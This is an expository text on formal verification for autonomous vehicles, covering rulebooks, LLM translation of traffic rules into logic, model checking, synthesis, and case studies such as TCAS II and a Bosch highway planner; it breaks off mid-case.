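Sometimes a car cannot obey all its rules. Suppose a load falls off a lorry on a two-lane road with a solid centre line and lands too close for the car behind to stop. If the specification contains both "never collide" and "never cross a solid line", no behaviour planner can satisfy it in this situation. An exception could cover fallen loads, but the specifier would have to think of every such obstacle in advance.

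In 2019 Censi and colleagues proposed a more general solution called a rulebook. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a set of rules with an order of priority, which is used to order the trajectories the car could take. Two rules can also have equal priority or no defined order. According to Manas and colleagues, Censi and colleagues put ethical rules such as not harming pedestrians first, then traffic laws, then customs such as taking turns to merge.

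Each rule r assigns a trajectory x a number r(x), which is zero if x obeys the rule and grows with the severity of the violation. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines trajectory x as at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ of strictly higher priority with r′(x) < r′(y). This means x may do worse than y on a rule only if it does better on a more important one.

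For the fallen load, suppose avoiding collisions ranks above respecting the solid line, which ranks above avoiding hard braking. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Option | Impact speed (km/h) | Distance over the line (m) | Braking (m/s²) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too close to stop, other lane empty | Brake in lane | 20 | 0 | 8 | |
| | Swerve across the line | 0 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
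| Too close to stop, car approaching in the other lane | Brake in lane | 20 | 0 | 8 | Yes |
| | Swerve across the line | 90 | 1 | 3 | |
| Far enough away to stop | Brake in lane | 0 | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| | Swerve across the line | 0 | 1 | 2 | |

In the first situation, swerving is worse than braking only on the solid-line rule, and it is better on the collision rule, which ranks higher. Braking is worse on collisions, and no rule ranks above that one, so it fails the test and the car swerves. With a car approaching, swerving leads to the worse collision, so the car brakes. In the last situation, neither option causes a collision. Braking is less comfortable, but it keeps the car from crossing the line, which matters more, so the car brakes again. The ranking therefore lets the car cross the line when that prevents a collision, without giving it general permission to cross.

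The test does not always determine which option to choose. If the specifier had not ranked the solid line against hard braking, neither option in the last situation would be at least as good as the other, and the planner would need some other way to choose. The table also applies only if the car knows what each option will lead to. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the method to uncertain outcomes.

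### Who chooses the ranking

A rulebook can make a contestable decision look like a technical setting. If a strict ranking puts avoiding collisions above staying behind a solid line, any improvement on the first rule outweighs any loss on the second. The car would drive 200 metres on the wrong side of an empty road to avoid touching a cardboard box at 1 km/h. The ranking also doesn't show the choices made in measuring violations. A collision rule that measures only impact speed gives the same score to hitting the box and hitting a child at the same speed. Mehdipour and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how far autonomous vehicles should follow prioritised rules.

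Defenders of rulebooks can reply that every planner has to make these choices. A planner that adds up weighted penalties also trades collisions against comfort, and a neural network does so in a way that nobody can read. A written ranking gives regulators and the public something specific to dispute, and the people who write it can fix a bad consequence by changing the rules. For example, they can separate collisions with people from contact with light objects, and rank the second below crossing into the opposite lane. They can also leave two rules unranked if they have no good reason to put one above the other.

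This reply is convincing as a comparison with hidden weights, but it doesn't show that any particular ranking is right. The public can also dispute a ranking only if the company publishes it. Waymo's change of priorities around school buses, for example, became public through a recall.

Some researchers try to derive the ranking from evidence. Helou and colleagues, whose work Mehdipour and colleagues describe, crowd-sourced judgements on 92 traffic scenarios and used them to compare a rulebook with machine-learned models. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous driving, sorts rules into groups such as safety-critical rules, road compliance and passenger comfort. It reorders these groups to suit the driving context and proposes a way to fit priorities to data. Such data can show what people prefer, but somebody still has to decide whose preferences count and which context the car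 is in. People may also prefer something illegal, such as rolling through a stop sign.

### Translating rules with language models

Formalising a traffic code by hand takes lawyers and engineers a long time, so researchers have tried to automate it with language models. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn et al., 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 20 rules about solid white lines, taken from German court decisions and translated into English. The model had to express each rule in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Every method gave the model the same 60 predicates, such as "driving on" and "overtake", and let it add others.

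| Method | Correct rules |
|---|---|
| Ordinary English, with 19 worked examples | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Simplified, more logical English, with 19 worked examples | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Ordinary English, with four guided stages and no examples | 15 of 20 (75%) |

In the guided method, the model first identifies who is doing what, under which conditions, and whether the rule is a duty, a ban or a permission. It then describes the scene, including unstated facts that the rule depends on, such as that the line separates opposing traffic. Finally, it writes the logic and a short explanation. Zin and colleagues found that the two simpler methods less reliably captured implied causes, exceptions, and the difference between duties, bans and permissions.

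Such an error can be small. In one of their examples, the rule prohibits using the oncoming lane to overtake on a road with a solid line. A translation that prohibited all overtaking on such a road would run without an error message but would stop a car from passing a bicycle within its own lane. New predicates create another risk. If one rule uses "driving on" and another uses "travelling on" for the same fact, the software treats them as unrelated, and a rule may never apply. Zin and colleagues had not yet built a check for this.

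With only 20 rules, a score of 75% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 51% to 91%, so the guided method's lead of three rules may be due to chance. GPT-4.1 is also well behind current models, which would probably score higher, so the kinds of error are likely to remain relevant for longer than the percentages.

The prompts in *TR2MTL* (2024) guide a language model to translate a traffic rule into temporal logic by breaking it into smaller rules, translating each one and joining the results. They include an explicit instruction to put "always", the operator that people most often forget, in front of rules that have no exceptions. *LTLGuard* (2026) restricts small language models to valid formulas and shows them similar examples, a combination that tended to give the largest gains in accuracy. It counts a translation as correct if it is logically equivalent to an expected formula,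 even if the two are written differently. This test is useful for measuring a translator's accuracy, but an engineer can't use it to check the translation of a new requirement, because there is no expected formula to compare it with.

Nor does a guarantee of valid syntax help much. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) describes a translator that builds formulas from a fixed catalogue of questions and therefore always produces a well-formed one. Its accuracy is

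P(correct) = P(in range) × P(correct given in range),

where "in range" means that the catalogue can express what the user intended. If the catalogue covers 90% of the intended formulas and the translator gets 95% of those right, the accuracy is 85.5%. For the rest, the user gets a valid formula with a different meaning.

Manas and colleagues warn that language models may invent rules, misread exceptions or reach inconsistent conclusions, which is especially dangerous if the model interprets the law while the car is driving. They consider controlled English, the approach that FRET takes, safer because ordinary software converts the legal experts' sentences into logic in the same way every time. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a language model to choose driving manoeuvres but verifies its choices against separate temporal-logic formulas, because the system's designers considered rules in a prompt too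 open to interpretation.

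## Checking every reachable state

The lane-change machine is small enough to search by hand for violations of its two properties, and doing so reveals a real fault. Models of aircraft and cars have far more states, so the search method determines what engineers can prove about them.

### Searching the lane-change machine by hand

The machine has four states, and the stored values i (side indicated) and d (side steered to) can each be None, Left or Right, so there are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 conceivable combinations. The search starts in Idle with both values at None and tries all six combinations of the inputs r and g. It repeats this from each new combination of state and stored values it reaches, until it finds no more.

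| Steps from the start | New combinations, with values as (i, d) | Total found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Idle (None, None) | 1 |
| 1 | Waiting (Left, None) and (Right, None) | 3 |
| 2 | Changing (Left, Left), (Left, Right), (Right, Left) and (Right, Right) | 7 |
| 3 | Finished, with the same four pairs | 11 |
| 4 | None | 11 |

Only 11 of the 36 combinations are reachable. The first property requires i to equal d in Finished, and two of the four Finished combinations violate it. Because the search goes one step further each time, it finds a shortest possible counterexample:

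1. The planner requests right. The car indicates right and waits.
2. The planner now requests left, and the gap is clear. The car steers left while still indicating right.
3. The manoeuvre finishes with i = Right and d = Left.

Each row of the transition table looks reasonable by itself. The fault arises because i stores the request from one step and d stores one from a later step. The coverage and conflict tests don't detect it because they don't check actions.

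### Two repairs

The obvious repair is to set d to i instead of r when the car commits. This leaves seven reachable combinations, one in Idle and two in each of the other states. The first property now holds. But if the planner requests right and then left with the gap clear, the car steers right, which violates the second property. This is arguably worse than the original fault. The input g describes the lane the planner is currently requesting, so the car would move right because there is a gap on the left.

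A better repair is to let the car commit only if the request still matches the indicator.

| From | Guard | Action | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | r = i, and g | set d to r | Changing |
| Waiting | r = i, and not g | none | Waiting |
| Waiting | r ≠ i | set i to None | Idle |

This version also has seven reachable combinations, and it satisfies both properties. A withdrawn request no longer needs its own rule because it is one case of r ≠ i. If the planner changes its request to the other side, the car cancels its indicator for one step and starts again.

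However, the repair allows the machine to go from Idle to Waiting and back forever, even when the gap is always clear, if the planner alternates between right and left at every step. This behaviour violates neither safety property. Model checkers look for such liveness violations by searching for a reachable loop in which the required event never happens. The specifier can rule out this loop by assuming that the planner keeps each request for at least three steps. After a switch of sides, the machine needs one step to cancel the old indicator, one to indicate the new side and one to commit. Somebody then has to check that the planner satisfies this assumption.

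### Three ways to search

The hand search is an example of explicit search, in which the software stores every state it visits. It usually also records how it reached each state so that it can reconstruct a counterexample. Pelanek calls this a brute-force traversal and considers it still the best approach in many practical areas, such as communication protocols. If the search runs out of new states without finding a violation, the property holds for the whole model, but if it runs out of memory first, the states it did not reach remain unchecked. A few million states are manageable, but 200 true-or-false variables have about 10^60 combinations.

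Symbolic search stores sets of states instead. For example, the formula "state = Finished, i ≠ None and d ≠ None" describes all four reachable Finished combinations of the original machine. The software calculates every state reachable from the set in one step, adds those states to the set, and repeats until the set stops growing.

Many symbolic tools store each set as a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one true-or-false variable at a time, in a fixed order, and ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". Merging identical parts can keep the diagram small even when the set is enormous, but its size often depends on the order of the variables. *Model Checking Large Software Specifications* (Chan, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of testing whether two n-bit numbers are equal. The diagram grows in proportion to n if the bits of the two numbers alternate, but exponentially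 if all the bits of one number come first, because it then needs a separate branch for each value of that number. For the product of two variables, no order gives a compact diagram.

Bounded model checking considers only runs of up to k steps. Clarke, Biere and colleagues (2001) divide it into two stages: software encodes the runs as a logical formula, and a satisfiability solver then looks for values that make the formula true. For a property P that should hold in every state, the formula is

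I(s0) ∧ T(s0, s1) ∧ … ∧ T(sk−1, sk) ∧ (¬P(s0) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sk)).

In the formula, I requires s0 to be an initial state, T requires each pair of neighbouring states to be a permitted step, and the last part requires a violation somewhere. For the original lane-change machine, the formula has no solution when k = 2 but has one when k = 3, and the values in that solution give the counterexample above.

| Method | What it stores | What it can prove | Where it stops |
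|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit search | Every visited state | The property holds in all reachable states | The states no longer fit in memory |
| Symbolic search with decision diagrams | Sets of states, as diagrams | The property holds in all reachable states | The diagrams grow too large |
| Bounded checking with a solver | A formula with one copy of the variables per step | No violation occurs within k steps | The solver takes too long as k grows |

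### Turning a bounded check into a proof

A bounded check is a complete proof for properties of single states if every reachable state can be reached within k steps. In the lane-change machine, three steps are enough. For large systems, the required k is usually unknown, so engineers need another way to rule out longer counterexamples.

TU Graz's *SAT-Based Model Checking* (2024) lists several techniques, including k-induction, which extends mathematical induction. The solver shows that the first k states of every run satisfy the property. It then shows that any k consecutive states that satisfy the property can only be followed by another state that does.

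The proof fails for the repaired machine with k = 1 because its second part covers every conceivable state, including Changing with i = Left and d = Right. That state satisfies the first property, which concerns only Finished, but the next step violates the property. With k = 2 the proof succeeds, because no step of the repaired machine leads into that Changing state.

Another technique is to prove a stronger statement, called an inductive invariant. Here, "i equals d in both Changing and Finished" is suitable. It holds at the start and every step preserves it, so ordinary induction is enough. Finding such a statement is easy for seven states but can take considerable skill for a real system.

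### Making the model smaller

Engineers can often avoid state explosion by checking a simplified model. *Using Abstraction and Model Checking to Detect Safety Violations in Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues, 1998) applies this method to a control panel that operators of a US military system use to prepare weapons for launch. In tabular form, the contractor's specification had 233 variables. Some were real numbers, so it had infinitely many possible states.

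The safety property they checked mentioned only three variables. The team removed every variable that could not affect those three, even indirectly, which left 55. Five of these were real numbers, but the specification mostly compared them with constants, so the team replaced each number with the interval it fell in. For example, a reading compared only with 9.2 and 14.8 needed three values: at most 9.2, between the two, and at least 14.8. Miller and colleagues later simplified altitudes in a similar way.

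One condition depended on the difference between two readings, which the intervals could not determine, so the team let the condition be true or false at random. The resulting model includes all the behaviour of the original and possibly more. A property that holds in the model therefore also holds in the original, but a counterexample may rely on behaviour the original lacks.

Spin, an explicit model checker, quickly found a violation in the reduced model. Heitmeyer and colleagues replayed it in a simulator of the full specification and confirmed a real defect that could damage the weapons system. The exercise, including the translation into tables, took just over one person-week. The contractor's document was unusually precise, which made the translation easier.

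Other reductions use the model's structure. With partial-order reduction, if two components take steps that do not affect each other, the search can often consider only one order. Symmetry reduction treats states as equivalent if they differ only in which of several identical components is doing what. For example, if a model tracks 30 aircraft, it rarely matters which aircraft has which number.

### TCAS II: 10^65 combinations

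The specification of TCAS II, the collision avoidance system for airliners, was a hard test of symbolic search. Chan and colleagues worked mainly with a preliminary version from March 1993. They translated about 30% of it from RSML, the language of Leveson's group, into the input language of the symbolic model checker SMV. The part they chose combines the advice about each nearby aircraft into one instruction for the pilot.

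The team represented each group of alternative states as a variable holding the current state, and each event as a true-or-false variable. Inputs such as altitude could take any value at the start of a step, then stayed fixed until the chain of internal events finished. The team modelled only one other aircraft and left most of its behaviour unspecified.

The model had 227 true-or-false variables, 134 of which represented altitudes and rates of climb or descent. It had about 1.4 × 10^65 possible states, and at least 9.6 × 10^56 of them were reachable, which is too many for any explicit search to store. SMV still checked each of the main properties in less than seven minutes on a workstation with 128 megabytes of memory.

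Reaching that speed took several changes. SMV handled whole numbers inefficiently, so the team at first reduced altitudes to 16 values. Some checks then finished, but 400 feet and 1,000 feet could become the same number, which made results invalid. Adding one bit to the variables sometimes increased the running time from 10 minutes to more than 10 hours. The team solved this by writing each number as separate bits and alternating the bits of different numbers in the diagram. Altitudes could then have 15 bits instead of four. The number of combinations rose from about 10^40 to 10^65, but the running time and diagram size less than tripled.

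The team still could not handle multiplication or division. Two functions in this part of the specification used them, so it let those functions return any value.

| Property | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting transitions are never possible together | Violated in an early version | The system's sensitivity level could go up or down under identical conditions |
| No advice to descend below 1,000 feet above ground | Holds | |
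| No advice to descend faster below 1,450 feet above ground | Violated | A condition had ">" where it should have had "≤" |
| The eight rules for the displayed target rate never overlap | Violated at first, then holds | The model let the other aircraft's logic reverse its advice in a way the specification prohibits |
| Advice to climb comes with a target of at least 1,500 feet per minute upwards | Violated | The display could keep a target from an earlier descent |

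The violation in the last row was the most valuable result. In the counterexample, TCAS II advises the pilot to descend, then to descend faster. When the situation changes, the advice switches to "climb", but the display still shows a target descent rate of at least 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot would see contradictory instructions during a possible collision. As far as Chan and colleagues knew, nobody had noticed this fault before.

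The other violations are weaker evidence for model checking. Heimdahl and Leveson had already found the conflicting transitions with their simpler test, and Chan and colleagues spotted the typing error while translating the specification. The overlap between display rules was a false alarm, although to remove it the team had to write down a previously implicit assumption about the other aircraft. The team had no access to later versions of the specification, so they did not know whether the faults remained.

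The model also contained no physics, so checking it could show that the advice was consistent but not that two aircraft would avoid each other if their pilots followed it. Chan and colleagues considered multiplication the most serious obstacle to checking the rest of the specification.

### Double failures in a car's control system

*Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner, 2020) reports that symbolic search was too slow for a system checked in a project involving BMW. The system was designed for Level 3 driving, so the car must keep braking and steering for a limited time after a failure. It has a primary control system and a backup, and an arbitration logic chooses between normal operation and three fallback modes. The team wanted to prove that the logic activates the right mode in time after any single failure or pair of failures.

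The model represented each electronic control unit as a state machine, with one step for every 10 milliseconds of operation. It had 69 state variables and 38 constraints in linear temporal logic. Its 42 failure states covered control units, power supplies and communication. The order of two failures could affect the correct mode, so the team counted each ordered pair separately. Together, the 42 single failures and 42 × 42 ordered pairs made 1,806 runs of the model checker. A program inserted each failure combination into a template and selected the relevant constraints.

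The team used the model checker NuSMV, as the flight guidance project did. With decision diagrams, some combinations used up the memory or ran for hours without finishing. One cause was constraints about the past, such as "fallback modes A and B have never both been active during this trip". For each mode, the team added a variable that became true when the mode was first active and stayed true. This made those constraints quick to check, but the whole set still took too long.

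Bounded checking solved the problem. With a bound of 70 steps, each constraint took less than 15 minutes to check, and all 1,806 runs took about 30 hours on 40 processor cores. The team based the bound on the design, in which startup takes 15 steps, each mode change has to finish within a certain number of steps, and the system should then be stable.

Seventy steps amount to 0.7 seconds of operation, so the check did not cover a second failure that comes a minute after the first. This case can be ignored if the system has by then settled into a state that the search already covered, which is plausible, but the bounded check does not prove it. For example, the search would miss a hidden counter that overflowed after two seconds. Fritzsch and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest using much higher bounds or estimating how many steps it takes to reach every state. A successful k-induction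 proof would also remove the limitation.

The model could also miss faults that depend on timing, such as one that occurs only when a control unit acts just before another's message arrives. In the model, all the units update at the same instant, whereas in the car they run at different moments and exchange messages over several networks. The team tried an older NuSMV option that runs the units separately, but it allowed a unit to pause for any length of time, which produced many counterexamples that could not happen in the car. Limiting the pauses would have required extra variables and multiplied the running time, so the team postponed this work.

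The project by Fritzsch and colleagues is good evidence that a team can check every pair of failures in a system of this size, within those limits. They do not list any design faults that the runs uncovered, so we cannot tell from their project how many faults such a check finds.

### Three methods and one lane-change fault

The fault in the lane-change example closely resembles one in software that the Swedish company Zenuity was developing for self-driving cars. In *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019) studied a module that manages the stages of a lane change. It receives requests from a planner to move left, move right or stay in lane, and sends commands to the path-planning software. The car could indicate right, check the right lane for traffic and, once that lane was clear, move left.

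An earlier study had found that the module could move the car to a different side from the one requested. Selvaraj and colleagues used a stricter requirement, that the car must always move to the side it indicated, and looked for the violation with three methods.

| Tool | What the team wrote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supremica | An extended state machine with 20 variables | Violation found in under a second, among 1,522,117 reachable states; counterexample of 43 events |
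| TLA+ with its model checker, TLC | A 250-line specification with 20 variables | Violation found; counterexample of 5 steps |
| SPARK | A new version of the program, with contracts | Inconclusive |

Supremica is a tool for supervisory control theory, which studies how a controller can restrict the events in a system. The team expressed the requirement as a second, small state machine. If the car finishes a lane change with different values for indication and movement, this machine enters a state it can never leave. Supremica checks whether the combined system can get stuck. It simplifies the component machines before combining them, which helps limit state explosion.

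In TLA+, the requirement was a condition on every reachable state, almost identical to the first lane-change property. TLC searched the states explicitly in order of distance from the start. Its counterexample was probably shorter because the team modelled a whole function as a single step in TLA+, whereas in Supremica they modelled reading the inputs, setting the outputs and checking for a change of state as separate events. An engineer may find the five steps from TLC easier to follow, but the 43 events from Supremica correspond more closely to lines of code.

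SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada with tools for proving that code meets its contracts. A contract states what must be true when a procedure starts and what will be true when it ends. The tools check one procedure at a time and do not search through the program's possible runs. This works well if each contract states everything that the proof of the next procedure relies on.

The lane-change machine shows the difficulty. Suppose a procedure carries out the step from Changing to Finished, and its contract requires i to equal d at the end. The procedure doesn't change either value, so it can satisfy the contract only if they were already equal when it started. The preceding procedure's contract must therefore guarantee that they are equal, and the same requirement carries back to the moment when the car commits. Writing these contracts amounts to finding the inductive invariant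 described above.

Zenuity's module was faulty, so no correct set of contracts could have led to a proof. But SPARK reported only that some of the promises might fail, and it gives the same kind of warning when the code is correct but the contracts are too weak. Selvaraj and colleagues could not tell whether the code or the contracts were at fault without much more manual work. They concluded that they should have broken the requirement down into contracts before writing the code.

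The comparison therefore doesn't show that SPARK is a worse tool. Supremica and TLA+ suit the design stage, when engineers need to check whether any sequence of requests leads to a dangerous state. Once the program is written, SPARK can rule out errors such as division by zero and numerical overflow, which would be much more complicated to model in Supremica or TLA+. The team also had to translate the original MATLAB code by hand for all three tools, so a proof in any of them would have applied to the translation, not the original code.

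The study shows how useful counterexamples are, but not which method would be best at finding an unknown fault, because this fault was already known. Selvaraj and colleagues considered counterexamples by far the best return on a company's effort, and suggested turning them into test scenarios for the real software. They found choosing how much detail to model and stating the properties formally harder than learning the tools.

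### Sampling runs when a full search costs too much

Robot software often has too many interacting parts for an exhaustive search. Statistical model checking instead simulates random runs of the model and estimates the probability that a run satisfies the property. The engineer chooses a margin of error and a confidence level, and these determine how many runs the tool needs. For a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, a standard bound is

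n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400 runs.

The formula does not include the number of states, so a larger model doesn't require more runs, although each run is slower.

*AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that prepares robot software for this kind of check. The tool takes a behaviour tree in the format the robot uses, and state machines that describe the tree's leaves, the other software components and the environment. It translates them into a standard format for probabilistic models, which a statistical model checker can read. It supports the robot framework ROS 2, including its messages and timers.

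They tested it on an assembly robot that has to recover if a block falls from its gripper. The model consisted of 14 state machines, and the property required that the robot either move the block successfully or start recovering within a time limit. With the margin and confidence level above, the estimated probability of satisfying the property was 0.499.

The recorded runs revealed the cause. Before the robot started to move the block, the behaviour tree checked whether it had fallen, but the tree did not check again during the movement because the designers had used a type of sequence node that does not repeat earlier checks while a later action is running. When Henkel and colleagues replaced it with a type that does, the estimate rose to 1. The verification took less than a second on an ordinary computer.

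The figure of 0.499 reflects the modellers' choice to make the block fall in half of the runs, since the robot failed nearly every time the block fell. Estimating how often a real robot would fail would require measuring how often blocks fall in practice.

Henkel and colleagues also compared their statistical method with BehaVerify, a tool that exhaustively searches the states of a behaviour tree. They tested both on a simulated robot that had to reach random places on a square grid. BehaVerify's running time grew exponentially with the grid's width and the statistical method's grew linearly, but BehaVerify was faster on grids up to about 110 cells wide. It also covers every state, so exhaustive search is the better choice as long as it finishes.

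Sampling is weakest for rare events, as Henkel and colleagues acknowledge. An estimate of 1 with a margin of 0.01 still allows one failure in every 100 runs. A fault that occurs once in a million runs has less than a 2% chance of appearing in the 18,400 runs, yet it would occur about once a day in a fleet that makes a million lane changes a day. Statistical checking is useful for finding common faults in a whole robot system, but the few decisions that can kill someone should have a model small enough to search completely.

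## Keeping the specification and the software in agreement

The proof that the repaired lane-change machine always moves to the side it indicated applies to its transition table, not to the code. If a programmer later finds the car slow to react and removes the condition that the request must match the indicator, the old fault returns to the code, but the proof still passes because the table hasn't changed. The model and the code can also differ from the start if someone translated the code into a model by hand, as Selvaraj and colleagues did with Zenuity's module.

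Krook (2022), in *Formal Methods and Safety for Automated Vehicles*, describes how a team built a tactical planner, also called a behaviour planner, that starts a safe stop if the vehicle loses its position or cannot plan a new path. The team developed the code alongside a model, which they checked with Spin, and found no errors in simulations or in drives with a real vehicle. Krook still considers keeping the model and the code in agreement a weak point, because every new version of the planner requires more manual modelling, which can introduce mistakes.

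Engineers can avoid much of this work by computing the controller from its requirements, extracting the model from the code, or learning a model from the software's responses to inputs.

### Computing a supervisor

Synthesis software computes a design that satisfies the requirements, given only those requirements and a model of the environment, whereas model checking needs a finished design. In supervisory control theory, a branch of synthesis, engineers describe the behaviour of the system they want to control, called the plant, as sequences of events. A supervisor observes the events and can forbid controllable ones, such as starting a lane change, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a gap closing.

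Let L(S) and L(P) be the event sequences that the supervisor S and the plant P allow, and let Σu be the set of uncontrollable events. A valid supervisor satisfies

L(S)Σu ∩ L(P) ⊆ L(S).

If the supervisor allows a sequence of events, it must also allow any uncontrollable event that can happen next in the plant.

To find such a supervisor, the software combines the plant with the specification and removes states as follows:

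1. Remove every state that violates the specification.
2. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state, since the supervisor could not prevent the violation.
3. Remove every state from which the system can no longer reach a marked state, which represents a completed task.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither removes anything.

The supervisor then disables only the controllable events that lead from a remaining state to a removed one, so it is called maximally permissive.

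The unrepaired lane-change machine, which has 11 reachable combinations of state and stored values, is an example. In this example, committing to the change is controllable and every other event is uncontrollable, including the end of a manoeuvre that has begun. Idle is the marked state.

| Pass | Combinations removed | Reason | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finished with i ≠ d (two) | They violate the first property | 9 |
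| 2 | Changing with i ≠ d (two) | The manoeuvre will finish, and the supervisor cannot stop it | 7 |
| 3 | None | Only committing leads from Waiting to the removed states, and the supervisor can forbid it | 7 |

The supervisor therefore allows the car to commit only when the request matches the indicator (r = i), which is the same condition that the manual repair added.

The manual repair also cancelled the indicator if the planner requested the other side. A supervisor cannot add that rule because it can only remove behaviour. If the planner requests right, then left, and keeps requesting left, the supervised car stays in Waiting forever with its right indicator on. The procedure allows this because the car could still return to Idle if the planner withdrew its request. Supervisory control, in the form that Krook uses, guarantees only that a task can still be completed.

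### Synthesis as a game

Reactive synthesis can guarantee that something eventually happens. It treats control as a game in which the environment chooses the inputs at each turn and the controller replies with outputs. The controller wins if the resulting infinite run satisfies

φe → φs,

where φe contains the assumptions about the environment and φs the requirements on the controller. If the controller has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does, the software returns it as a state machine. If not, no controller can meet the requirements under those assumptions.

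For example, suppose the car must eventually change lane whenever a request for the left lane persists. The environment can win by never opening a gap, so synthesis fails. The specifier could add the assumption □◇g, which means the gap is clear infinitely often. The controller can then win by indicating left, waiting for a gap and committing. However, the whole formula is true whenever the assumptions φe are false, so the guarantee no longer holds if an assumption fails on the road.

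For linear temporal logic in general, the worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Many tools therefore accept only a restricted form called GR(1), for which the time grows polynomially. Leaving out the starting conditions, a simple GR(1) formula looks like this:

(□A₁ ∧ □◇A₂) → (□G₁ ∧ □◇G₂).

A₁ and A₂ are assumptions, and G₁ and G₂ are guarantees. There can be several conditions of the □◇ kind on each side.

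Specifiers sometimes have to rewrite a requirement to fit GR(1). In Krook's safe-stop project, the vehicle had to keep reaching its goal or eventually stop safely for good. If s means "safely stopped", the second option is ◇□s, which GR(1) does not allow. Krook replaced it with □◇s ∧ □(s → ○s), which requires the vehicle to stop at some point and never to leave a safe stop. This is stricter, because the original formula would let the vehicle stop, drive on and stop again permanently. The stricter formula did no harm here because the team wanted the first safe stop to be final.

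### What happened when Krook synthesised planners

One of Krook's case studies was an attempt to patch the faulty lane-change module from the Zenuity comparison using synthesis. According to *Modeling and Synthesis of the Lane Change Function of an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), the fault existed in the real software as well as in the model, and manual changes to the model had failed to remove it. Synthesis looked promising because the model and the requirements already existed.

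The simplest supervisor that Supremica produced as a separate machine had 700 states, too many to inspect by eye. Supremica could also express its result as extra conditions on the existing transitions, which programmers can easily turn into if-statements. These conditions showed that the supervisor satisfied the specification by restricting the inputs that the module could receive, not by correcting the module. The real module cannot restrict its inputs.

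The same thing can happen in the lane-change example. If the model treats the planner's requests as controllable and the car's own decision to commit as uncontrollable, the synthesis procedure prevents the planner from changing its request from right to left while the car is waiting. No run then violates the property, but the result is useless as a patch. Krook traces the failure to the verification model, which did not separate the module from its environment. Synthesis, unlike model checking, requires the model to specify which choices belong to the controller.

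Krook's team also tried to synthesise the safe-stop planner, using both supervisory control and GR(1). They could reuse the requirements from the earlier verification with few changes, but these were incomplete. When engineers verify an existing planner, they can specify just the properties they want to check, because the code already determines the rest of its behaviour. For synthesis, they must also specify the rest of the behaviour they want, or the resulting planner may meet every stated requirement and still behave in unwanted ways.

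The main obstacle was foreseeing how several properties would interact. For example, two reasonable rules for the lane change are to indicate for at least three steps before moving and to cancel the indicator as soon as the gap closes. In dense traffic where no gap lasts three steps, a car that obeys both never changes lane. This consequence is not stated in either rule, and a long list of requirements can have many like it. Krook found the results very difficult to understand once they had more than about 20 highly interconnected states, and compares the problem to explaining a machine-learned model. Inspection revealed errors in both the environment model and the requirements for the safe-stop planner, but it would not be practical for a planner with tens of thousands of states.

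Missing requirements are easier to see in a supervisor than in a GR(1) controller. A supervisor keeps every permitted action available, so an action that should have been forbidden remains visible. The GR(1) controllers returned only one output for each input. That output may look like the result of a requirement when the synthesis software merely happened to choose it, and it may disappear the next time somebody adds a requirement and runs the synthesis again.

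Choosing the right level of detail was also hard. The requirement "do not collide" refers to positions, but a planner synthesised for a road of a particular length works only on that road. In one study, Supremica came close to its memory limit with a road only 100 steps long. For the safe-stop planner, Krook used broader states such as "driving" and "stopped", which made the planner more general but left more to be shown about the low-level controller by other means. The thesis develops a way to merge detailed states automatically without changing which requirements a controller can enforce, as long as those requirements do not use the "next" operator. Krook demonstrates the method on a robot in a maze and calls for tests on more problems.

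With synthesis, engineers do not have to keep a hand-written controller in agreement with its requirements, because they can generate a new controller whenever the requirements change. At present it seems most useful for supervisors small enough for their authors to read. Krook also suggests using it early in a project to build a trial planner from the current requirements, so that engineers can see what behaviour those requirements produce before anyone writes the real software.

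### Extracting a model of a highway planner

A company with a working planner is unlikely to replace it with a synthesised one. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, König, Heinzemann and colleagues instead built a toolchain that produces a new model whenever the code changes. They used it on the behaviour planner of Highway Pilot, an automated motorway driving system that Bosch was developing with Cariad, Volkswagen's software company. The part they checked decides when to move into a faster lane and has more than 1,000 lines of C++.

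The toolchain translates the C++ through an intermediate language into the input language of the model checker nuXmv, which can handle variables that can take infinitely many values. It then connects the planner to an environment model in a loop. The environment model gives the planner the positions and speeds of other cars, the planner decides what to do, and the environment model calculates the next traffic scene.

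Special comments in the planner's code link its variables to those of the environment model. For example, a comment can record that the planner's "agent.v" is the same quantity as the environment's "ego.v", the speed of the automated car. These comments usually need to change only when the planner starts using new data. Developers without experience in model checking could make the routine updates, and experts could handle the more complex ones. If the planner needs information that the environment model lacks, somebody has to extend the model, which takes much more work.

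The environment is a straight road with three lanes, all in the same direction, and each step represents one second. At every step, each other car can have any whole-number acceleration from −8 to 6 metres per second squared. It can also begin a lane change, first indicating and then crossing the line, and abandon the change at either stage. The model allows harsher manoeuvres than König and colleagues expect on real roads, provided the automated car can always avoid a collision by staying in its lane and braking immediately at up to 8 metres per second squared. The model assumes perfect sensors and control.

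The property was that the car never has a "blamable crash", in which its outline overlaps that of a car in front. The planner violated this property in two ways, both related to how it stored traffic. For the car's own lane and each neighbouring lane, it recorded only the nearest car in front and the nearest behind.

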